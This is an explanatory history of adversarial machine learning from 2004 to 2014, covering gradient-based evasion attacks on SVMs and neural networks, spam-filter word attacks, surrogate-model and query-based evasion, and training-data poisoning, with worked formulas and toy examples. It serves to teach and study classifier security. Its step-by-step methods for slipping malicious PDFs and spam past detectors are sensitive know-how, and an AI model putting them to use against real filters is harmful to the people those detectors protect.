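# The parallel discovery of evasion attacks and adversarial examples, 2012 to 2014

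## What did the two groups discover?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Computer security researchers call this an evasion attack when the model has already been trained and the aim is to avoid detection, for example by altering a malicious file so that a malware detector fails to flag it. In 2013, two groups of researchers who did not cite each other published methods for computing such inputs. Both methods use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's output fastest.

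One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), worked in Cagliari, Tübingen and Potsdam. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, they trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They took a 3 that the model labelled correctly and adjusted the grey levels of its pixels step by step until the model labelled it a 7. In the simplest version of the attack, the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. The digits were a demonstration, and the group's practical target was software that screens PDF files for malicious code.

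The other group, at Google, New York University and Montreal, worked with photographs and much larger models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make such a model misclassify an image by adding a change too faint for a person to notice. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* reprinted the best-known example in three panels. The first is the original photograph, which the model labels a school bus. The second is the pattern of distortions, and the third is the sum of the two, which still looks like a school bus to a person but which the model labels an ostrich.

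### Classifiers and their scores

Both groups attacked classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as 3 or 7, malicious or legitimate, school bus or ostrich. Someone first has to turn the input into a list of numbers, called features. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a digit, the features are the 784 brightness values. For a PDF file, they might be the number of times each possible keyword occurs in the file's internal structure.

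Most classifiers first compute a continuous score for an input x, the discriminant function g(x), and then compare it with a threshold to choose a label. For example, a malware detector with a threshold of zero labels files with positive scores "malicious" and files with negative scores "legitimate". The inputs that score exactly zero form its decision boundary. A classifier with many classes computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score.

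Both attacks of 2013 exploit the classifier's score, which carries more information than its label. A classifier may label two files "malicious" but give one a score of 40 and the other 0.1. The second file needs far less alteration to evade detection.

Three kinds of classifier come up repeatedly, and they differ in how they compute g(x). A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant: g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Its decision boundary is flat (a straight line for two features, a plane for three).

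A support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that places the boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. In its linear form it has the formula just given. In its kernel form it compares the input with stored training examples:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its class label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its learned weight, and k is the kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it shrinks. An input close to many malicious examples and far from legitimate ones therefore gets a high score, and the boundary can bend around clusters of examples.

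A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer outputs the scores. "Deep" networks have many layers. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear SVMs, kernel SVMs and small networks with a single intermediate layer, while Szegedy and colleagues reported a puzzle about deep networks.

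The weights in all of these classifiers come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them until the classifier's outputs fit a set of examples with known labels. The weights then stay fixed while the classifier receives new inputs. Researchers call the first period training time and the second test time, or deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or the model, at the training stage and evasion attacks at deployment. In 2013 both groups worked only at test time, changing the input and leaving the training data and the weights alone.

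### Why the gradient shows what to change

Suppose a toy spam filter counts three words. It computes a score of 2 × (count of "prize") − 1.5 × (count of "meeting") + 0.01 × (count of "the") − 1, and blocks any message that scores above zero. A message with two instances of "prize", none of "meeting" and ten of "the" scores 4 − 0 + 0.1 − 1 = 3.1, so the filter blocks it. Deleting every "the" only lowers the score to 3.0, so the message is still blocked. If the spammer instead adds "meeting" three times, the score falls to −1.4 and the message goes through. Deleting both instances of "prize" would also work, with a score of −0.9, but would defeat the purpose of the message.

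The gradient of this score is the list (2, −1.5, 0.01). Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay put. The sign shows which way to move the feature and the size shows how much the move is worth. For a small change δ to any input, the new score is approximately

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

where ∇g(x) is the gradient at x. To lower the score, an attacker moves against the gradient.

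For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, and the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every message. In kernel SVMs and neural networks, how much a given pixel matters depends on the values of all the other pixels, so the most important features can differ from one input to the next. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli of the Cagliari group recall that their problem was how to find the features that count most in a nonlinear classifier and then change them. The answer, they write, was "readily available", since the gradient is by definition the direction of greatest variation.

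The attack is like walking downhill to the sea in fog. Two features are the coordinates on a map, the height of the ground is the score, and sea level is the threshold. The attacker's file starts on a hill and has to reach the water. The attacker cannot see the coast but can measure the slope underfoot, take a short step in the steepest downhill direction, and measure again. In the linear case, the ground is a flat ramp, and one measurement gives the direction for the whole walk. On curved ground, the attacker has to work out the direction again at each step, and the walk can fail because it ends in a hollow above sea level or because the ground is level at the start. An image of a digit has 784 coordinates instead of two, which is impossible to picture, but the calculation is much the same.

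The same procedure can produce a chosen wrong answer. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who finds the direction in the space of pictures that raises the probability of "cat", then pushes a picture of an airplane a little that way. It also explains why the attacker wants a score. If the output is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture slightly changes those numbers, so the attacker can see whether it helped. When the model outputs only the word "airplane", a tiny change almost always leaves the output the same, and the slope is zero in every direction. Hiding the scores does not remove the weakness, because an attacker can train a similar model, compute gradients on that, and try the resulting inputs on the original.

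Anyone who trained neural networks in 2013 was already familiar with gradients, because training uses them. The training gradient measures how the error would change if the weights changed, with the examples held fixed, and the weights are then adjusted to reduce the error. The attacks instead use the gradient of the score or the error with respect to the input, while the weights stay fixed. In a neural network, backpropagation can compute both gradients, because it works backwards from the output through the layers and can continue past the first layer of weights to the input. Going from training a network to fooling it therefore took little new mathematics, which may partly explain why two groups with different interests both did it within a few years.

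### How to measure a small change

The two groups defined "a small change" differently, but both reduced the differences between the original input and the altered one to a single number.

The L1 distance, or Manhattan distance, is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. If the features are keyword counts and the attacker can only add keywords, the L1 distance is the number of keywords added, which makes it a natural measure for files. The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It extends ordinary straight-line distance to many dimensions.

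The choice between L1 and L2 affects how an altered picture looks. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 by either measure. Brightening a hundred pixels by 0.01 each is also a change of 1 in L1, but only 0.1 in L2, because squaring makes small differences count for little. A limit on L2 therefore allows faint changes spread over the whole picture, whereas L1 depends only on the total change, however it is spread.

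The way an attacker limits the size of a change affects which features the attack alters. To lower a linear score as much as possible under an L1 limit, the attacker changes the feature with the largest entry in the gradient, and moves to the next only when the first has reached the end of its range. Under an L2 limit, the attacker changes every feature in proportion to its entry. According to Biggio and Roli, an L1 attack on an image alters a few pixels heavily and leaves something like salt-and-pepper noise, while an L2 attack alters all the pixels slightly, making the result hard to distinguish from the original by eye. Biggio and colleagues used L1 in 2013 for both the digits and the PDF files, while Szegedy and colleagues used L2. This choice explains some of the visible contrast between the altered 3 and the altered school bus, though the two groups also had different goals.

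### The order of events

The earliest date for the discovery, 2011, comes only from Christian Szegedy's memory. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he told Alexandr Wang, then the data company's chief executive, that he had discovered adversarial examples that year and set them aside until his co-author Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper. Popular Science puts the discovery two years before a first paper in 2014, which implies a date of about 2012. Neither account cites a document from the time, so the first row of the table is less well supported than the others, which record publications.

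| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Szegedy first observes adversarial examples, as he later told Scale AI |
| 23–27 September 2013 | ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, takes place in Prague; its proceedings contain the evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues |
| 21 December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues post *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on arXiv, a public server for research papers |
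| 14–16 April 2014 | The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) takes place in Banff, Canada, with the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in its conference track |
| 21 August 2017 | The evasion paper appears on arXiv |

The evasion paper was published about three months before the adversarial examples paper, although Szegedy recalls that the observation at Google came first, by about two years. The arXiv dates in the last row reverse the order of publication, because the evasion paper was posted there nearly four years after the other.

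Such dates can show who published when, but not whether there was one discovery or two. Vassilev and colleagues write that the groups "independently discovered" an effective method of generating adversarial examples, and treat the two papers as instances of one technique. Biggio and Roli also write of a "parallel discovery", but add that it started from different premises. Even if the method was the same, the findings may have differed, since showing that an adversary can evade a detector is not obviously the same as showing that an imperceptible change can make an image classifier fail.

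The groups' different premises help explain why they described their results in such different terms. The Cagliari group and its partners asked how an adversary might escape detection, so they wrote about attackers and what attackers know. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see that change in the background or in the structure of the object. The change turned out to be almost invisible, and they wrote about it as a curious property of networks.

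Credit for the discovery has not followed the order of publication. ICLR (2024) named *Intriguing properties* runner-up for its first Test of Time award and said the paper's idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks". Years earlier, Biggio and Roli had objected to histories that begin the field in 2014, and had traced its first work to 2004.

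## What did security researchers know about evading classifiers before 2013?

Spammers were evading machine-learning filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. They added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When engineers changed a filter to catch one trick, the spammers switched to another. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They tried to calculate what each side should do, assuming that each knew the other's costs and payoffs.

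The adversary gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change to a message. Its best strategy is to find the set of changes with the smallest total loss that brings the message under the filter's threshold, and to leave the message alone if that loss exceeds the gain. Dalvi and colleagues worked this out for naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filters. A naive Bayes filter estimates how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and adds up the logarithms for the whole message. This makes it a linear classifier whose weights are the log ratios.

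Their main test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Without an adversary, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When an adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Even an adversary that could only replace words with synonyms got 408 past the filter.

The same paper describes a defence, an adversary-aware filter that adds up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into it. The filter missed only 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. But this result depends on the filter's designer knowing the adversary's costs and strategy, which a real designer would have to guess. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it did not settle down. The innocent words that the adversary added became common in spam and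 stopped helping it get past the filter, so the adversary dropped them. After a round without them, they looked innocent again.

### Why a linear filter is easy to evade

A filter might check a message for seven words, add up the weights of those it finds, and block the message if the total is above 3.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| viagra | +3.0 |
| free | +1.5 |
| click | +1.0 |
| regards | −0.4 |
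| thanks | −0.8 |
| attached | −0.9 |
| meeting | −1.2 |

The message "free viagra click" scores 5.5, which is 2.5 too high. A spammer who knows the weights adds words in order, starting with the one that has the most negative weight. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 4.3, "attached" lowers it to 3.4, and "thanks" lowers it to 2.6, so the message goes through. Two words would not be enough, because the best two lower the score by only 2.1.

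The attack is easy because each word has the same weight in every message, so the spammer can sort the words by weight once and reuse the list. For example, "free viagra" scores 4.5 and needs only "meeting" and "attached" to pass the filter. A more suspicious message needs more words, added in the same order.

Real spammers cannot usually read the weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could achieve by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. They gave the attacker one blocked message, one accepted message and a cost for each change, and defined the goal as the cheapest message that the filter accepts. In their basic cost function, the cost of a message x is

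a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. With all the prices equal to 1, this is the L1 distance.

The attacker first turns one of the two messages into the other, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The messages just before and after the flip differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. In the toy filter, "free viagra meeting" scores 3.3, just over the threshold. Adding "regards" lowers the score to 2.9 and the filter accepts the message, so the attacker learns that "regards" has a negative weight without seeing a score.

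If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can also learn the size of the weights. Starting from a point close to the boundary, the attacker changes one feature until the label flips. The smaller the change needed, the larger the weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close as desired to the minimum cost with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

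The problem is harder when features are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But an attacker can settle for an approximate solution. Their algorithm starts from an accepted message and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

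They tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes directly. With a dictionary of about 23,000 words, evasion took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 word changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. A list of the 1,000 most common words cut the median queries to about 25,000 and 10,000, respectively. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the algorithm never found a pair of messages to start from.

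In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that could be added to many different spam messages to get them past a filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, adding fewer than 150 words would get half of the blocked spam through without any test messages. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words to do the same.

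The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. But its most negative feature supplied 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes's. The more accurate filter was therefore easier to evade for anyone who could find its strongest features. Standard accuracy tests would not have revealed this because they use messages that nobody has altered to evade the filter.

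### How the subject broadened

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Marco Barreno and colleagues, classified attacks on all kinds of learning systems, not just spam filters. As Biggio and Roli present the scheme, it separates causative attacks, or poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which include evasion. It also separates attacks on integrity, which let a harmful input through, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that legitimate users can't use the system. Finally, it separates attacks aimed at particular inputs from those aimed at any input. Adding good words to spam is an exploratory attack on integrity.

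Spam filters were also vulnerable to causative attacks. In 2008 Nelson and eight colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a filter's training messages could make the filter unusable by filling those messages with dictionary words. A well-informed attacker could instead target one expected email and keep it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

Other researchers worked on defences. Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis, in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), trained classifiers to keep working when an adversary deletes the most useful features from an input. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where deleting a feature means blanking a pixel. Researchers were therefore already studying adversarial changes to digit images seven years before the altered 3, but Globerson and Roweis wanted a classifier that would still work with missing pixels. They did not look for small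 changes that would make an existing classifier mistake one digit for another. Biggio and Roli describe a related defence for linear spam filters, developed before 2010, which spread the weight evenly over many words so that a spammer would have to change more of them.

By late 2012, the subject had its own workshops and a journal issue. Biggio and Roli list a 2007 workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, the annual AISec workshop, and a Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop on "Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security", held in Germany in September 2012. The titles suggest that participants saw their work as part of computer security, with machine learning as both a tool for defenders and something new to defend. Researchers who trained image classifiers and had no interest in spam or malware had little reason to attend.

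Even the most general results on evasion covered only certain shapes of boundary. Blaine Nelson and colleagues (2012) extended Lowd and Meek's query methods to convex-inducing classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it labels malicious or the inputs it labels legitimate form a convex set. This includes linear classifiers, whose flat boundary has a convex set on each side, and detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and reject everything outside it. They showed that an attacker can find close to the smallest change that evades such a classifier without reconstructing its boundary.

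When Biggio and colleagues introduced their attack in 2013, they wrote that earlier work on evasion at test time was limited to linear and convex-inducing classifiers. An SVM with an RBF kernel is not necessarily convex-inducing, because its boundary can bend in both directions.

### The belief that nonlinear classifiers were safer

Many researchers mistook this gap in the attacks for a strength of the classifiers. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones was becoming popular around this time. The idea had some logic, since no single list of good words works for every input to a nonlinear classifier.

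The clearest evidence for the belief came from a detector of malicious PDF files. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) classified files by their structure alone, ignoring their contents. A PDF file is roughly a tree of nested objects, and each feature recorded whether a certain path through the tree was present. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, occurs in files that run JavaScript when opened. With 6,087 such features, an SVM with an RBF kernel missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,800 legitimate ones.

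They then tried to evade their own detector. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier but could only add content, since removing parts of a malicious file might break it. Adding a single feature was enough to evade a decision tree, which classifies a file through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. To evade a linear SVM, the attacker added the path with the most negative weight, as in the toy spam filter. The altered file that fooled the linear SVM did not fool the RBF version.

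Šrndić and Laskov tried a mimicry attack, which disguises a malicious file as a legitimate one. They trained an RBF SVM on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 legitimate files, and picked the legitimate file it classified most confidently. They then copied all of that file's features into the feature lists of 5,000 other malicious files. The SVM then missed 30 of those files, up from 28. The paper gives this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut a linear SVM's detection accuracy to about 50%.

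They admitted they had no rigorous explanation for the difference. They guessed that an attacker controls only the structure of the file, while the features that matter to the RBF classifier lie behind a nonlinear transformation that is "mathematically hard to invert". They also suggested that a classifier that is easy to interpret is easy to evade, since the decision tree was the clearest and the weakest of the three. In their slides for the NDSS security conference in February 2013, they advised against disclosing decision trees used in security applications.

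This experiment is better evidence about the mimicry attack than about the classifier. Šrndić and Laskov used the RBF classifier only to choose the disguise, then gave all 5,000 files the same one, regardless of where each lay relative to the boundary. They did not use the classifier's score to choose additions for each file. Biggio and Roli later made a similar objection. They argued that the attack was in effect suited to linear classifiers, and that how well a system resists an attack designed for a different target is weak evidence of how it would fare against one designed for it.

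Šrndić and Laskov had identified the problem that a better attack would have to solve. They wrote that evading the RBF classifier was a nonconvex optimization problem, in which a downhill search can get stuck. Such a search isn't guaranteed to find the best evasion, but an attacker only needs one that works.

Another attack on structural detectors from the same year used no optimization. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) described "reverse mimicry", which starts with a legitimate PDF file and hides malicious content inside it, so most of the structure is legitimate. They reported that this easily defeated structural detectors. All three also co-wrote the evasion paper, as did Šrndić and Laskov.

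### Where the gradient came from

Biggio and colleagues credit part of the idea behind their evasion attack to work on medical images. Polina Golland, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had used outlines from brain scans to train an RBF classifier to tell whether a hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, belonged to a person with schizophrenia or a healthy person. The classifier could separate the two groups, but doctors could not learn from it how the shapes differed.

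Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (NIPS 2001) proposed a way to find, for any input, the small change that would make it more like the other class while changing as little else as possible. She called this the discriminative direction.

The method relies on how kernels work. A kernel SVM in effect maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space of many more dimensions, where the boundary is flat. Let w be the direction perpendicular to that boundary. A small step dx in the input moves the mapped point by some amount dz. Only the part of dz that lies along w changes the score, so Golland treated the remainder, e, as irrelevant change. She looked for the step of a given length that makes e as small as possible, where

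‖e‖² = dz·dz − (dz·w)² / (w·w)

The product dz·w equals ∇g(x)·dx, the change in score that the gradient predicts, and dz·dz follows from the second derivatives of the kernel, so neither product requires computing the mapping itself.

For linear and RBF kernels, every step of a given length moves the mapped point the same distance, so dz·dz is constant. Minimizing e then means making dz·w as large as possible, so the best step follows the gradient. This is not generally true of other kernels. With a polynomial kernel, for example, the mapped point moves further in some directions than in others, so the discriminative direction may differ from the gradient.

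Golland drew the results as deformations of the hippocampus, coloured to show where the surface would have to move inwards or outwards. The main difference was in the bulbous head of the hippocampus, and the deformations for a patient and a healthy subject were similar but had opposite signs. Golland wanted to understand how the two groups differed, and the work involved no adversary. A single small step was enough for this purpose, whereas an attacker usually needs many.

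The security researchers' own experience with gradients came from attacking training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2012, asked how much damage one well-chosen training example could do. They took an example from one class, gave it the label of the other, and adjusted its features to maximize the errors of the resulting SVM on a separate set of examples. They measured those errors by

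L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ g(xₖ))

where x_c is the poisoned example, the xₖ are the separate examples, and the yₖ are their correct labels, +1 or −1. An example adds nothing to the sum if the SVM classifies it correctly by a comfortable margin, and adds more the further it falls on the wrong side.

The poisoned example affects g through training, although it does not appear on the right-hand side. Moving it changes the learned weights αᵢ and the constant b, so the attacker needs to know how they change. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked this out from the conditions that a fully trained SVM must satisfy. Requiring those conditions to hold before and after a tiny move determines the changes in αᵢ and b, which give the gradient of L with respect to x_c. The attacker moves x_c a short step along this gradient, retrains the SVM and repeats until the errors stop growing.

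They tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), using a linear SVM and 100 training images. In the runs they showed, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image also changed in ways a person could recognize. For instance, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

Their method also worked for nonlinear kernels, though they showed this only on artificial data with two features. Earlier attacks on such classifiers had produced points in the kernel's high-dimensional feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn back into an image or a file. The new formula needed only the derivative of the kernel with respect to the input, so the attacker could adjust the input directly. For the RBF kernel, this derivative is proportional to k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x), and the same expression appears in the evasion attack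 of 2013.

The poisoning attack differed from evasion because it interfered with the SVM's training, which caused mistakes on ordinary test digits that nobody had altered. When people date the discovery of gradient attacks to "2012 to 2013", 2012 refers to this attack on training data and 2013 to the attack on test inputs. The poisoning paper ends by suggesting that its method might help put "various evasion strategies" into practice, which it leaves for future work. Laskov co-wrote that paper, and the following February he and Šrndić presented the RBF detector that had withstood their mimicry attack, but they had not tried a gradient attack on it.

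## How did the 2013 evasion attack on SVMs and neural networks work?

The attack began as a response to the RBF detector of PDF malware that had withstood a mimicry attack. Biggio and Roli say they read Šrndić and Laskov's account of the detector and asked themselves, "what if the attack is carefully-crafted against nonlinear classifiers, instead?" In 2010 they had treated evading a linear classifier as an optimization problem, in which the attacker lowers the classifier's score as much as possible with a limited number of changes. They now extended this approach to classifiers with curved boundaries, with Šrndić and Laskov among their co-authors.

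The robustness that prompted the question later turned out to result from a programming error. Šrndić (2017), in his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, explains that the code should have disguised each malicious file as the most legitimate-looking file in the legitimate set, but it picked the most legitimate-looking file in the malicious set. The attack made malicious files resemble another malicious file, so the SVM detected them. When Šrndić fixed the code, the attack was highly successful and accuracy fell to 50%. He believed that other researchers would soon have spotted the mistake if he and Laskov had released their code.

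An attacker could therefore defeat that detector without using a gradient, but copying every feature of a legitimate file can take many changes. The gradient attack shows how effectively an attacker can evade detection with only a few.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Biggio and colleagues started with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change the data. They took its structure from a framework Biggio and Roli had developed with Giorgio Fumera, also at Cagliari. Malicious inputs are class +1, and the classifier labels an input legitimate if its score is below zero.

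Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker wants the most confident wrong answer, which means the lowest possible score g(x). They rejected the weaker goal of just getting the score below zero, because the defender could easily defeat such an attack by moving the threshold. Suppose an altered file scores −0.1. If the defender blocks everything above −0.5 instead of everything above zero, the detector catches the file, with a few more false alarms. A file that scores −4 would still get through, and a threshold low enough to stop it might also block many of the legitimate files. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 book chapter that restates and extends the attack, Biggio, Corona and colleagues add that assuming this stronger goal gives the defender a worst case to plan for.

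The paper covers two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier and can compute its score and gradient directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the classifier's type and the features it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, for example by intercepting network traffic, and trains a surrogate classifier with its own score ĝ(x). If the target classifier responds to queries, the attacker can label the surrogate's training data with the target's outputs, so that the surrogate learns the target's mistakes as well. The attacker then computes an evasion against the surrogate and tries it on the target.

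In both cases, the altered input must stay within a distance d_max of the original, x⁰. The distance represents how much the changes hinder the attacker. For example, a PDF file with a lot of added content takes longer to transmit, which lowers its infection rate.

These assumptions lead to a short formula for the attacker's problem:

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

With perfect knowledge, ĝ is g. Some applications add constraints, such as keeping brightness values between 0 and 1. The defender can solve the problem for a range of limits d_max and plot the error rate against them to get a security evaluation curve. Of two classifiers that are equally accurate on unaltered files, one may fail after three changes and the other after thirty.

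### The gradient for each classifier

A linear classifier's gradient is simply its list of weights, w. For a kernel SVM, the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the kernel:

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)

For the RBF kernel, each term contains

∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

The vector x − xᵢ points from the stored training example to the attacker's input. The attacker moves against the gradient, so each malicious example pushes the input away and each legitimate example pulls it closer. Because of the factor k(x, xᵢ), nearby examples have almost all the influence.

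The gradient is expressed in the original features, so it shows the attacker which keyword counts or pixels to change. The attacker does not need to invert the nonlinear transformation that Šrndić and Laskov had credited with protecting their detector. This works for any kernel whose gradient the attacker can compute, including polynomial kernels.

The neural networks in the paper had a single intermediate, or hidden, layer. Each unit applies a sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Hidden unit k computes δₖ(x) = s(Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ), and the output is g(x) = s(Σₖ wₖδₖ(x) + b). The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of feature i on the output:

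∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(x)(1 − δₖ(x)) vₖᵢ

The weight vₖᵢ connects feature i to hidden unit k, and wₖ connects that unit to the output, so the sum includes every path from the feature to the score. The remaining factors are the slopes of the sigmoids. The slope g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. A small change to a file therefore barely affects its score when that score is close to 1, which marks the file as almost certainly malicious.

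### How the search gets stuck, and the mimicry term

Kernel SVMs can have flat regions too. Imagine a detector with a single feature, one malicious training example at 0 and one legitimate example at 10:

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 10)²) + 0.1

This detector labels a file legitimate only if it lies close to x = 10. A malicious file at x = 1 scores 0.47. Moving it to the right lowers the score quickly at first, but at x = 3 the score is 0.1001 and the slope is only −0.0007. The file would have to reach about x = 8.5 before its label changed, and a search that follows the slope is likely to stop long before then because the slope is so close to zero.

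Biggio and colleagues pointed out that training does little to determine the score in regions without training data. If the boundary closes around the malicious examples, an attacker who moves away from them will end up on the legitimate side. If it closes around the legitimate examples, as in the toy detector, the same move may lead into an empty region that the classifier still labels malicious. Limited knowledge makes this worse, because a surrogate trained on a small sample may disagree with the target in such regions, so an input that evades the surrogate might not evade the target.

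They therefore added a term that rewards the attacker for getting closer to known legitimate examples:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum over the n legitimate examples available to the attacker is a kernel density estimate, which is larger where those examples are closer together. The bandwidth h controls how far each example's influence extends, and λ controls how much weight the attacker gives to resembling legitimate examples relative to getting a low score. Biggio and colleagues called this term the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

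In the toy detector, setting λ = 1 and h = 10 adds a slope of about −0.05 at x = 3. This is nearly seventy times as steep as the classifier's score, and the search follows it to the legitimate example at 10.

The mimicry term also makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues note that it can also make the search miss empty regions that the classifier already labels legitimate, especially when the allowed change is small.

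### The algorithm

The search combines these parts in a loop:

1. Start from the original malicious input, x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and rescale it to length one.
3. Take a step of fixed size t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰, or breaks another constraint, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
5. Repeat until a step lowers F by less than a small constant ε.

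The published pseudocode subtracts the two values of F in the wrong order in the last step. Anyone who followed it literally would stop after the first successful step.

Some features, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a file, must be whole numbers, so they need a different kind of step. Computing F for every possible single change would take many evaluations, so the algorithm uses the gradient to pick the permitted change that should lower F most. It makes that change only if F actually falls, because even the smallest whole-number change may overshoot a dip in F.

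### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues designed the digit experiment to show how the algorithm changes an input. They trained a linear SVM on 100 randomly chosen images to distinguish 3s from 7s, treating 3 as the malicious class. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge and started from a 3 that the SVM classified correctly.

The attack could change the pixels by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 255. With pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this was an L1 budget of 5000/255, or about 19.6. This equals turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, although the attacker could spread the change over many more. Each step used 10 grey levels, so the budget allowed 500 steps.

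Without mimicry, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon labelled the image a 7, though even after 500 steps it only weakly resembled one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The difference shows that the SVM would label an image a 7 if it was sufficiently unlike the training 3s, even if it did not look convincingly like a 7.

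The experiment provides little evidence about nonlinear classifiers because its target was linear, and researchers already knew how to evade linear classifiers. The paper illustrates the attack on a single image of a 3 and gives no success rate. The budget also limited only the total change to the image and did not require the change to be hard to see.

### Adding keywords to PDF files

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from the Contagio collection and 500 legitimate files from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, repeated this five times, and averaged the results.

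The features came from an earlier detector by Maiorca, Giacinto and Corona, which counts how often each keyword occurs in a file's structure. Each training set yielded about 100 keywords. Biggio and colleagues capped every count at 100 so that a few unusual files would not dominate.

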